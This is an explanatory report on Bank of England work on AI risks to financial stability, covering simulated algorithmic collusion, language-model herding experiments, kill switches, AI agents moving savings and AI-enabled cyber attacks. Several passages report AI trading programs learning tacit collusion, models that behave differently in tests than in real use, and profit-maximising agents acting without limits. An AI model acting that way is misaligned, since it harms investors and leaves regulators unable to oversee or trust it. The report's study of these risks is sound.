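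Agents could also learn by trial and error to coordinate, without anyone telling them to. This is closer to collusion than to herding, and it can harm a market even when the market looks calm.

### Collusion without an agreement

Two traders might both know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110. Each share they buy raises the price by 1. If each tries to earn as much as possible that day, each buys about 3.3 shares and makes a profit of about 11. If they both held back and bought 2.5 shares, the price would rise less and each would make 12.5.

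One of them could cheat by buying 3.75 units, which would earn it about 14 that day. But if the other trader then went back to buying 3.3 units every day, both would earn 11 again. The cheat would gain about 1.6 once and lose about 1.4 every day after that. A program that tries different order sizes and records the results can learn that smaller orders earn more over time, without contacting the other program or having any concept of an agreement.

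Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), a simulation from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and its partners. Their trading programs learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had earned a reward. The programs had private information about an asset's value and traded the asset in a market with uninformed investors and a dealer who set prices. They learned to earn more than competition would have allowed. According to 凤凰网's summary, they never communicated but reached manipulated prices by repeatedly responding to each other.

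Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In fairly quiet markets, the programs learned to punish one another, much as in the example above, because each could detect from the price when another had traded too heavily. In noisier markets they could not detect this, but they still traded too little. Large orders sometimes lost money by bad luck, and the programs stopped placing them before learning that they were profitable on average. Because all the programs learned in the same flawed way, they all traded cautiously, which raised their profits as a group.

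The finding is awkward for regulators because they mostly look for an agreement when enforcing competition law, and in the noisy markets the programs did not even have a strategy of cooperating. A firm could inspect its own program and find nothing that referred to a rival.

In the worked example, collusion leaves the price at 105 instead of about 106.7, so other investors get a price further from the true value of 110. Nobody dumps shares, so the study is better evidence that AI could make markets less competitive than that it could cause a crash.

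Its programs also had an easier task than real traders do. They could practise for a very large number of rounds in a market whose rules stayed the same. In a real market, competitors come and go, and a firm would soon switch off a program that lost money while it learned. Firms can train programs in simulators first, which weakens this objection, but a habit that a program learns against copies of itself may not last against unfamiliar competitors.

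### An experiment in which AI herded less than people

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested herding directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave language models the same kind of task that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino gave financial professionals in an experiment published in 2009.

In this kind of experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and participants trade one after another. Each sees the previous trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader's hint points to 100, that trader expects the asset to be worth 70 on average and buys. The dealer infers the hint from the purchase and raises the price to 70.

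Now suppose the next trader gets a bad hint. The good and bad hints cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 on average, and the trader should sell at 70. A trader who buys anyway, because the last one did, is herding. As long as the dealer keeps adjusting the price correctly, traders always do best by following their own hints.

The language models made the rational choice in roughly 60% to nearly all of the cases, depending on the set-up, while the professionals did so about half the time. The models relied mostly on their own hints and less on what others had done. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles that grow because investors copy each other.

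However, when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profits, as real funds certainly will, the models could be led to herd in situations where herding was rational. Herding can be rational when the dealer is slow to adjust the price. After two purchases based on good hints, the asset is worth about 84 on average, and even a trader with a bad hint would value it at 70. If the dealer has raised the price only to 60, that trader should buy, and so should everyone who follows. The models also showed some human biases, presumably picked up from their training text.

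The experiment has a more basic limit as a guide to financial stability, because every trader gets a separate hint. This excludes the most worrying case, in which agents share a model and read the same news. Even agents that sensibly ignore one another will all sell if each draws the same wrong conclusion from the same article. The original experiment had also been in print for years, so the models' training data may have included it and the textbook answer.

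*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Alejandro Lopez-Lira, 2025) came closer to simulating a full market, with language models trading a single dividend-paying share with each other. Lopez-Lira instructed some models to look for cheap shares, some to follow trends, and others to act as dealers. The models followed their instructions, and the market produced both reasonable prices and bubbles, depending on which types of trader took part.

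The wording of the instructions strongly influenced how the models traded, so similar instructions at many firms could make their trades similar too. This is partly good news for regulators, because firms can change instructions far more cheaply than they can build a new model. But a simulation's results also depend on the instructions its designers write, and a fund is unlikely to share its real instructions with an academic or a central bank.

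### Project Logos

The Bank of England's own experiment is Project Logos, which it runs with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Two BIS innovation centres take part, one in London and one serving the euro area. The BIS describes the plan on its page *Project Logos* (2026), last updated on 4 June 2026.

In the simulation, some portfolio managers are language models and others follow fixed rules. The central banks want to compare how the two kinds divide their money among investments under controlled conditions. They will study how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes the models' decisions more or less alike.

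Fixed rules make a useful baseline because a researcher can predict exactly what they will do. For example, a fund might have a rule to keep 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds. If it starts with 60 in shares and 40 in bonds and shares fall by 10%, it has 54 in shares out of a total of 94, so it buys about 2.4 more to return to 60%. A market full of such funds has buyers whenever share prices drop. A language model with the same portfolio might treat the fall as a warning and sell instead. If enough models did so, replacing rules with AI would make the simulated market less stable, even if each model could give a sensible reason for selling.

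A simulation also lets researchers replay the same day with one thing changed. They could give half the managers a different AI model, or delay a news item, and see whether the managers still sold together. Researchers can't make that comparison in a real crisis, and the Bank's first system-wide exercise didn't allow it either, because it used a single scenario.

BIS's *Project Logos*, a summary of the project's aims, says the partners also want to study how shocks grow under stress and explore ways to change the models' behaviour. They plan to build a working prototype and publish a report of their observations. The BIS gave no results in June, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described the research as under way on 27 November.

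The project's focus on portfolio managers limits what it can show. A fund that reviews its investments once a day can cause a spiral of forced sales over a week, but the fastest crashes happen in minutes and involve dealers and high-speed traders. The simulation's prices also depend on its designers' assumptions about how orders affect prices. If they assume that dealers are always willing to buy, herding will look harmless.

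The models may be the larger problem. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the version the central banks study could be obsolete by the time their report appears. Breeden also noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent might therefore take more or less risk in a simulation than it would with real money. The partners intend the simulation to be reusable, so they should at least be able to repeat it with each new generation of models.

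### Hall's warnings

Jonathan Hall, the FPC member who told MPs in 2025 that the Bank could run an AI-driven scenario, was already worried about trading algorithms in 2024. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) explored two ways firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability, and illustrated them with two well-known examples from AI research.

One was an image-recognition model that labelled a panda as a gibbon after researchers altered the picture in ways people could not see. A trading model could fail in the same way, by reacting absurdly to a small, harmless change in the data. The other was an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It works perfectly, but its designers gave it a bad goal. A trading model told to maximise profit without limits carries a similar risk, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024).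 Breeden gave the same warning later that year.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech to a quantitative finance workshop, which the Bank of England published as *Principals and Agents*. In economics, a principal relies on an agent to act for them, and the usual difficulty is that the agent has its own aims. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

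Liquidity is the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price, and it depends on dealers who are always willing to quote one. Suppose ten dealers will each buy up to 10 units of a bond, and seven of them use AI agents that stop quoting when the price falls by 2% in a minute. That rule is prudent for any one dealer, but when the price falls that fast, the amount dealers will buy drops from 100 units to 30, just as investors want to sell. Human dealers also pull back in a crisis, as the Bank's first system-wide exercise found, but agents could all do it at the same instant, before anyone had time to call a client or look for a bargain.

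The three dangers don't always occur together. Agents that had learned to collude might trade quietly and profitably for years, and the market might look healthy. The evidence for collusion is also stronger than the evidence for a sudden loss of liquidity. Dou and colleagues produced collusion in a simulation, while the evidence for a loss of liquidity comes mostly from how earlier generations of trading programs behaved.

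### Kill switches and the case against them

In her June speech, Breeden said the simulations could also explore guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This remedy was more drastic than the public-interest goals for agents that she had mentioned to MPs. She raised it as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

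Bailey called for an AI kill switch at the end of September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A kill switch for AI in general is broader than a halt to trading.

Financial markets already have both devices on a smaller scale. UK firms that trade by algorithm must each have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Many stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading for everyone after a large fall. Breeden's suggestion would combine the two by stopping many firms' agents together.

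The best argument in favour is that a short pause can work. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The recovery began after an exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in the main share index futures contract for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return. Breeden also thinks it unrealistic to have a person check every action an agent takes, and if she is right, some automatic limit will also be needed.

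But stopping the agents also stops the ones that are buying. Suppose investors want to sell 100 units of a share and others want to buy 80, so 20 go unsold. Agents account for 50 of the sales and 60 of the purchases. If the authorities switch off all the agents, 50 units remain for sale but only 20 are wanted, which leaves 30 unsold. The proportion left unsold rises from 20% to 60%. The authorities would need to know what the agents were doing to tell whether a halt would help.

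Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they see coming. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers that closed the stock market for the day after a fall of 7%. On the fourth day, the market hit that limit within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. Agents could learn to anticipate a halt faster than people do, because selling early would be profitable.

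A sudden stop could also leave firms with half-finished trades. An agent might have bought £50 million of shares and be about to sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in their price. If it stopped before selling the futures, the firm would be left with a risk it never meant to take. The firm would still have to meet demands for collateral during the halt, and might have to sell other assets in a market that was still open to raise the money.

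Officials would also find it difficult to decide what to switch off. A person who follows an AI model's advice word for word has the same effect on prices as an AI agent, without being one. Most gilts are traded directly between dealers and investors, so no single exchange could stop the trading, and a UK halt would not bind a fund that traded from New York. Officials would have only minutes to judge whether the agents were faulty or were reacting correctly to very bad news.

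Regulators could still impose narrower limits. They could let agents keep quoting prices and reducing their risks but stop them from opening new positions, or they could slow agents down instead of stopping them. Project Logos may be able to compare these options in a simulation, which is far safer than finding out in a real market that a kill switch makes things worse.

### Agents that move savings and make payments

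In its November 2026 report, the FPC looked at AI agents beyond trading. Recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents, the committee said, according to the Bank of England. Agents still played only a limited part in the financial system's most important functions, Business Quarter reports, but the committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

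Its concern about herding extends to ordinary customers. Agents that act for savers could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond to a shortage of cash. This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

A bank might have £10 billion of insured savings. International liquidity rules assume that about 5% of the most stable deposits would leave in a 30-day crisis, which would be £500 million for this bank. If customers with a fifth of the money had agents that moved their savings whenever a rival paid more, £2 billion could leave in a day, without any panic or doubt about the bank's safety. The bank could raise its own rate to keep the money, but it would then earn less on its lending. Savers would be better off in normal times, but banks that depend on customers' inertia would have less reliable funding.

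Agents mostly haven't reached this stage. Breeden said in June that shoppers and shops had so far used them mainly for recommendations, while people still made the payments. Technology companies and payment firms are working to automate the payments too, so that people could ask an agent to book a holiday or order groceries. In the survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within the next year.

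Business Quarter reports that some financial firms have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. That may prevent fraud and would slow a run on deposits, but it also protects a bank from competition. Breeden worries about the market splitting into "walled gardens", in which each company's agents work only with its own partners.

The FPC also found no settled answer to who should pay when an agent makes a bad transaction. A bank would first have to establish which system started the payment, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. The Bank is helping to design the UK's next retail payments system with agents in mind, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should apply to them. Breeden questioned whether rules that apply regardless of technology would remain sufficient in both trading and payments, because they were not written for autonomous agents.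 She went further than in her letter to MPs three months earlier, which had defended the existing approach.

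## Testing for AI-enabled cyber attacks, May to December 2026

Cyber risk was the most urgent of the three AI dangers worrying officials, because by spring 2026 software companies were using AI to find flaws in their code, and attackers could use it to find flaws too. Few firms, by contrast, let AI agents trade on their own. Cyber risk is also the only one of the three for which the Bank has committed to a dedicated AI scenario for firms.

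### What changed in spring 2026

In a Bank of England survey of financial firms from the first half of 2026, before the latest AI models came out, 82% of respondents put a cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, said in a speech that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, had reported over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

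The new models could do much more of an attacker's work without help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the best models two years earlier could complete only short, self-contained cyber tasks. In its spring 2026 tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out multi-stage attacks that would have taken skilled professionals days. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. The newest models were also the first to complete both of AISI's harder tests, which simulate attacks on small company networks.

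But nobody was defending those networks, whereas a large bank has staff and software looking for intruders around the clock. On 9 July the Governor told the Treasury Committee's chair that the simulations did not prove that models could reliably attack well-defended targets (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). He added that nobody should count on this limit lasting. In November the Bank of England reported further progress, so the spring results probably understate what models could do by the end of the year.

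Bailey had first reacted more dramatically, saying in April that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at his request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities he chairs, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

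On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the threat, to fix flaws more quickly, and to prepare for flaws in their suppliers' software as well as their own.

### How a broken system becomes a financial problem

A cyber incident can threaten financial stability if it stops firms from paying each other. Suppose four banks each pay Bank A £1 billion an hour and receive £1 billion an hour back. Each of the four keeps £2.5 billion in cash for payments. An attack then stops Bank A from sending money but not from receiving it. The other banks each lose £1 billion an hour and run out of cash after two and a half hours. By then Bank A holds £10 billion of their money, and they can no longer pay each other either.

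The other banks could probably manage a short outage by stopping payments to Bank A sooner or borrowing from the Bank of England. An outage would be much harder to manage if a shared supplier failed and several banks lost their payment systems at once.

Financial markets also depend on working systems. In the first system-wide exercise, firms would have met about £80 billion of margin calls by handing over securities. If the systems that transfer securities were down, firms could not do this on time, and a fund with plenty of gilts could still default.

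The public might also lose confidence. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) describes a worst case from the UK government's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite data at the core of the financial system. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who doubted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money. A bank's capital would be little help, because a bank can have enough money to pay everyone and still be unable to prove how much it owes each customer.

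### When the repair causes the outage

AI could also cause disruption without an attack, because firms that learn of more flaws have to change their software more often. A faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. In the euro area, malicious acts caused a relatively small share of banks' major incidents, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

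When a bank learns of a possible flaw, it has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and work out which systems contain it. Then it must get a fix, known as a patch, test it, and install it without breaking anything else. AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than it has sped up these later steps. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, but had reported only 1,596 of them, or 7%, to the people who maintain it. Palo Alto Networks, a US security company, usually publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. In May it published 26, and AI had found most of the underlying problems.

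The effect on outages can be large even if each patch is very safe. If a bank installs *n* patches a month, and each has a probability *p* of causing an outage, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one outage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With invented numbers, this gives:

| Patches a month | Chance that each causes an outage | Chance of at least one outage that month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
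| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000, with less testing | 0.2% | 86% |

The bank could test each patch for longer, but then attackers would have more time to use the flaw. Firms faced a similar choice in October 2026. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reports that security agencies responded to a global cyber threat by urging organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline. Whether or not AI was involved in that threat, a hurried update or a precautionary shutdown can interrupt a service that customers need.

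Bailey told MPs that the volume of patching could become a risk to the whole system even if nobody used AI maliciously. This is a reason to test how firms cope with constant patching as well as how they respond to an attack.

### The three scenarios of July 2026

In its July report, the FPC said that the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get access to them, and how quickly firms adapt. It set out three scenarios:

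| Scenario | Conditions | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders stay ahead | Models do not rapidly become better at attacking, attackers do not quickly get access to them, and firms adapt fast enough | Constant patching, outages caused by fixes, and reliance on a few AI companies for defence |
| Disruption spreads through shared suppliers | Models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets by themselves; large firms adapt, but many smaller firms and suppliers lag behind | One failure at a supplier, in a common piece of software, or in energy or telecoms affects many firms |
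| Unfixed flaws pile up | Models rapidly become better at attacking, attackers soon get them, and firms adapt too slowly | Attackers hit several firms or suppliers at once, or firms rush out untested patches |

The scenarios differ mainly in who can keep up with repairs. Suppose a bank learns of 100 flaws a week and fixes them all, and AI then raises the number to 300. If AI also helps the bank fix 300, its backlog stays the same, as in the best case. If the bank can fix only 200, the backlog grows by 100 a week and passes 5,000 within a year, which is closer to the worst case. In the middle scenario, the bank fixes all 300 but relies on a small supplier that can still fix only 100.

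In the worst case, suppliers may also be unable to help all their clients at the same time. If a supplier can restore five clients at once and each takes two days, the last of 40 clients that fail together is back after 16 days, compared with two days if it had failed alone. A bank that had planned for a two-day outage might be unprepared from the third day on.

The FPC did not estimate the likelihood of the three scenarios. The best case requires all three of its conditions to hold, and the one about attackers' access already looked doubtful by November. The Bank reported that month that open-weight models had become more sophisticated. Developers publish these models' parameters, so anyone can run and alter them, and users can often remove their safeguards easily. In July the Bank cited evidence that open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Anthropic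 revealed Mythos in April, so on that estimate an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between August and December 2026.

Martin reported on 1 September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that attackers had not yet widely exploited the newly disclosed flaws. This was evidence against the worst case, so the middle scenario seems to fit late 2026 best, although only a few months had passed without mass attacks.

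### The case that AI helps defenders more

Software companies have some advantages over attackers. AI developers gave trusted organisations early access to the most capable models, and heavy use of those models is still expensive for a small criminal group. A software company also has its complete source code, which an attacker often lacks, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its usual rate.

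AI has also found flaws that people had missed for years, including some in OpenBSD, an operating system designed with security in mind. Attackers cannot use those flaws against anyone who has installed the fixes. Developers will keep introducing new flaws, but AI can check code before release. If that becomes routine, software could become safer than it was before AI.

The main difficulty is that an attacker may need only one flaw. If a bank has 1,000 flaws and fixes 99% of them, ten remain. Many flaws are useless on their own, and the bank has other defences, but the bank still has to succeed far more often than the attacker.

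The optimistic case also fits software makers better than banks. Mozilla can fix Firefox itself, but a bank may run decades-old systems and depend on suppliers for many of its patches. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Smaller financial firms may have simpler systems, but they have fewer specialists to install and check the fixes.

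In July the Bank tried to spread the benefits by launching the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where financial firms with access to advanced models meet regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. The Bank's *Frontier AI* page for the forum covers how to build a "harness", the software around a model that lets a firm use it for cyber defence in a controlled way. Firms need these controls because a model that can search a bank's systems for weaknesses could damage them by mistake.

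Defenders may well gain more from AI than attackers in the long run, once they have fixed most of the old flaws. Until then, the danger is greater, because AI will reveal flaws faster than many firms can fix them. A stress test in 2027 can help with that period.

### Bailey's letter to the G20

In a letter that the Financial Stability Board published on 31 August, Bailey raised the issue with the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of major economies. The board summarises him as calling cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Some press reports described it more strongly, as the most immediate concern for the whole financial system. Bailey also warned about government debt, private credit, high share prices and the growing use of borrowed money to buy shares.

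Bailey asked governments to make the safe release of AI models a priority, since many countries still have no safeguards for this. Bank regulators can do little about it themselves. He advised financial firms and technology suppliers to prepare for simultaneous failures at several firms or in technology they share.

He also wanted them to be able to restore important systems from "bare metal", which means wiping the machines, or starting with new ones, and reinstalling everything from clean copies. This takes longer than switching to a backup, but a backup that copies data continuously may also copy whatever the attackers changed. In his July letter to MPs, Bailey mentioned another option, a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum service while a firm rebuilt its main systems. The Bank was considering whether to expect either option for the systems that matter most to financial stability.

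The FSB cannot impose rules on its members, so the letter's effect depends on what national authorities do. The letter's advice on simultaneous failures closely matches the approach the Bank had already chosen for its tests.

### Critical third parties

Shared suppliers are central to the FPC's middle scenario, and the critical third party regime is meant to cover the most important ones. Once the Treasury designates a company, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA can set requirements for the services it provides to the financial sector, such as testing them and reporting serious incidents. A bank that uses such a company is still responsible for managing its own risks. On 9 July Bailey wrote that he expected the first designations within days.

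The four companies due to come under the regime that month are a small part of the problem. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, EconoTimes reports, and the FPC's middle scenario focuses particularly on smaller suppliers. A company that maintains software for 30 banks could disrupt them all and still be too small for designation, a gap that Bailey acknowledged. Open-source software might have only a few volunteers maintaining it and no company for the Treasury to designate. Stress tests can help because firms that work through the failure of a service may discover that they all depend on the same obscure supplier.

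### What earlier cyber stress tests found

In a CORST, the Bank presents firms with a hypothetical disruption. The firms estimate how it would affect their services, send in data and attend workshops on how they would respond. The Bank also invites organisations it does not regulate to observe and advise. Staff report the results to the FPC. In July 2025 the FPC decided that future tests could look beyond payments and settlement.

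The Bank of England said the 2022 test, in which data in a retail payments scheme became corrupted, showed that firms had to plan for limiting the harm to customers as well as for sending payments another way. If a bank cannot trust a file of wage payments, sending it by another route only spreads any errors. The bank could instead give customers credit for a few days while it checks the data. The FPC also used the results to revise its tolerance for disruption to payments and settlement.

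The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to each other. One of its main findings was about when to disconnect a firm that has been attacked. A payment system that cuts off an infected bank completely protects its other members but also stops that bank's payments. The Bank wanted firms to understand the different kinds of disconnection so that they could keep some links open where the risk allowed. The FCA also clarified how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when a firm prioritises the payments that matter most for financial stability.

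Like the first system-wide exercise, these tests have the weakness that their results depend on firms' own estimates of how they would cope. A badly prepared firm could also decline to take part.

CBEST, the Bank's security testing scheme, provides more concrete evidence. Testers use intelligence about real attackers to try to break into a firm's live systems, whereas US regulators focus more on discussion exercises, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The 2025 results again revealed gaps in firms' basic defences. These gaps matter more when AI makes them easier to find. But CBEST examines one firm at a time, so it can show that attackers could get into a bank, but not what would happen to everyone else.

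### The exercises planned and held in late 2026

In October 2026 the financial industry rehearsed its response to disruption at a global cloud provider. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance, ran the simulation. The CORST under way that year used a matching scenario, so the Bank can compare what firms did in the simulation with the effects they estimate in the longer test.

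The Bank announced its next steps with its November report. It is planning the frontier AI scenario for the 2027 CORST and updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, Business Quarter reports. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA also opened a consultation on how firms should manage cyber risk. The consultation runs until 26 February 2027, and the proposed guidance explains how existing rules apply without adding new ones.

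In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high effect on their risks over the next two years. Because this figure combines moderate and high responses, it shows how widespread the concern is more clearly than how serious firms expect the effect to be.

The authorities planned another exercise for December to practise coordinating their own responses to several frontier AI incidents at once. As of early December, there was no public report that it had taken place. The exercise should be useful because the authorities would have to make some decisions that no single firm can make. For example, if three banks and a payment system failed on the same morning, officials might have to decide which service most needed help and what to tell the public before anyone knew the cause.

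### What an AI scenario could add in 2027

A bank whose payment system has stopped has many of the same problems whether or not the attacker used AI, so the AI scenario is only worth running if it changes the disruption itself. The changes could follow Bailey's July letter, in which he said the Bank expected its cyber tests to put more weight on several firms failing together, on failures that spread through technology suppliers, and on having less time to contain an incident. A demanding scenario might also include a second attack before firms have recovered from the first, or a patch that breaks a system they have just restored.

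Timing will be a problem because AI models are improving quickly and the current CORST will take about 15 months from its launch to its findings. By early 2026, METR estimated that the length of software task the best models could complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, that length would grow about thirteenfold over another 15-month test. The Bank could keep the findings useful by specifying which services fail and for how long, without specifying which AI model the attackers used.

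## Whether AI should be the subject of the next system-wide exercise

By early December 2026, six weeks after Bloomberg's story, the Bank of England had not named a subject for its next system-wide exercise. The only AI scenario it had promised to put to firms was the cyber scenario planned for the 2027 CORST.

The Bank has time to decide. Its second exercise, on private markets, should finish in the first half of 2027. The Bank waited about a year between the first exercise and the launch of the second, and the same gap would put the next launch in the first half of 2028. If that exercise took as long as the first, its final report would come out in mid or late 2029. The Bank could move faster, but firms may well not receive the questions until 2028, so the case for choosing AI depends on how much they will rely on it by then.

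### The November judgement

In its report of 26 November, the Bank of England argued that AI was making the financial system more interconnected as AI financing spread and firms relied more on the same technologies and suppliers. Meanwhile, higher interest rates were reducing some households' spare income and making governments' debts harder to sustain. The FPC concluded that several weaknesses were now more likely to cause problems at the same time.

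A connection between two dangers can make them more likely to happen together, even if neither becomes more likely overall. Suppose a crash in AI shares and a serious outage at a shared supplier each have a 5% chance in a given year. If they are unrelated, both happen in the same year about once in 400 years, and a regulator can reasonably test them separately. If a crash raises the chance of an outage that year to 20%, both happen in the same year about once a century.

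So far the connections have caused little damage, even during the autumn's swings in AI shares. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported on 3 November that the FPC saw a greater chance of linked shocks but had kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%. Banks build up this extra capital in normal times and can use it in a crisis. An exploratory exercise suits a risk that the committee has warned about but not made banks hold more capital against, because its purpose is to find out how serious the problem is.

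### What separate tests would miss

The following sequence is an illustration with invented numbers, not a Bank scenario.

On a Monday, poor results from an AI company send technology shares down by 15%. A hedge fund that bought such shares with borrowed money has to give its bank £300 million of collateral by Wednesday evening. It has £100 million in cash and plenty of gilts, so it would normally hand over both and sell no shares. But on Tuesday morning a cyber attack disables a supplier whose software several banks use to transfer gilts. The fund cannot transfer its gilts, so it sells £200 million of shares instead. If 30 funds do the same, they sell £6 billion of shares in a market that is already falling, which leads to more demands for collateral.

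The fund's bank could agree to wait for the gilts, and it probably would when markets are calm. But in the first system-wide exercise, banks worried about which client would fail next, and a bank with that worry has good reason to insist on payment.

Each of the Bank's existing exercises covers part of this sequence:

| Exercise | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price analysis, July 2026 | The fall in AI shares | Trouble in the gilt market, and any outage |
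| First system-wide exercise | Funds' sudden need for cash | A crash centred on shares, and any outage |
| Private markets exercise | A long squeeze on company finance | Cyber attacks and most lending to data centres |
| CORST | The outage and the recovery | Most of the effect of falling markets on funds |

Geopolitical tensions might lead to a market crash and a cyber attack at the same time. In July the Bank of England warned that these tensions made cyber attacks more likely and that an attack could make other strains worse. The same tensions can push share prices down, and a hostile state could choose to attack in a week when markets were already weak.

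An AI exercise would also help establish who has lent to AI companies. The Bank thinks financial firms may struggle to know their full exposure, because the money reaches AI companies by many routes. Much of the lending is recent. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. AI companies made up only 1% of a leading index of US high-yield bonds at the end of 2025, but they issued 41% of new US high-yield debt, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026.

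A system-wide exercise starts with a request for this kind of information. In the private markets exercise, the Bank had details of more than 520 companies before any firm had worked through the scenario. A similar survey of AI lending would be useful even if the scenario that followed were poor.

The MPs who called for AI stress tests in January 2026 were more concerned with preparing firms. More than three quarters of UK financial firms already used AI, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). A system-wide exercise would give some practice, but only to the firms that took part.

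### The case for waiting

The Bank has concluded that its earlier tests of banks covered economic damage on the scale of an AI crash, so it might learn little from another exercise about whether banks are safe. But those tests did not cover hedge funds that need cash or an outage that stops them from paying.

Few firms let AI trade by itself, so an exercise on AI traders might produce little more than guesses. Jonathan Hall of the FPC told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall thought the Bank should monitor how AI use grew and look for risks it had missed. If it found a problem, it would usually talk to the firms involved first. Bank staff have since begun detailed studies of AI agents in trading and payments, and it would make sense to finish those before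 designing an exercise on such agents.

This is a better reason to delay the design than to reject the subject. In June 2026 Breeden told policymakers to expect "more frequent technology surprises", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. If the Bank waits until many firms use trading agents and then spends 18 months on an exercise, it will get the results long after it first needed them.

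Other subjects may be more urgent than AI. Bloomberg's sources did not name the alternatives, but government debt is an obvious candidate. Yields are high, and a small number of hedge funds make similar leveraged trades in several countries' bond markets. The Bank could cover both subjects by running an exercise on government bonds that began with an AI crash. This would test the government bond market, which the Bank's July analysis assumed would keep working.

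Firms may also need a break between exercises. If the Bank keeps to its two-year cycle, the largest banks will face a capital stress test in 2027, the year the private markets exercise ends and the Bank runs its AI cyber scenario. Much of the work would fall on the same risk and treasury staff. Private funds and foreign firms can decline to take part, and those that agree may give less careful answers if their staff are tired.

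Critics also warn that stress tests can create false comfort. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), by Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, argued that tests of whole banking systems are poorly suited to giving early warning in calm times, though they can help authorities manage a crisis that has already begun. One reason was that the models of the time were poor at showing how a modest shock could grow into a crisis. System-wide exercises address some of this criticism because firms report how they would react. But if the Bank reported that the system could cope with an AI crash, investors might feel safe borrowing more.

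On balance, there is a good case for waiting if the exercise would mainly be about AI traders. The case for waiting is much weaker if the exercise would examine who would lose money and need cash in an AI crash, because the debt already exists and is growing quickly.

### What other authorities have tested

The European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve both warned in November 2026 about an AI bubble, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). Minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee also showed that some members raised the possibility of a half-point rate rise in December. A fall in AI shares while interest rates were rising would be a harder test than the Bank's July scenario, in which government bond markets stayed calm.

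Like the Bank, the ECB studies the dangers separately. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) covers the use of AI by financial firms and the wider economy. Another special feature in the same ECB review covers AI and cyber attacks, and a box covers AI debt.

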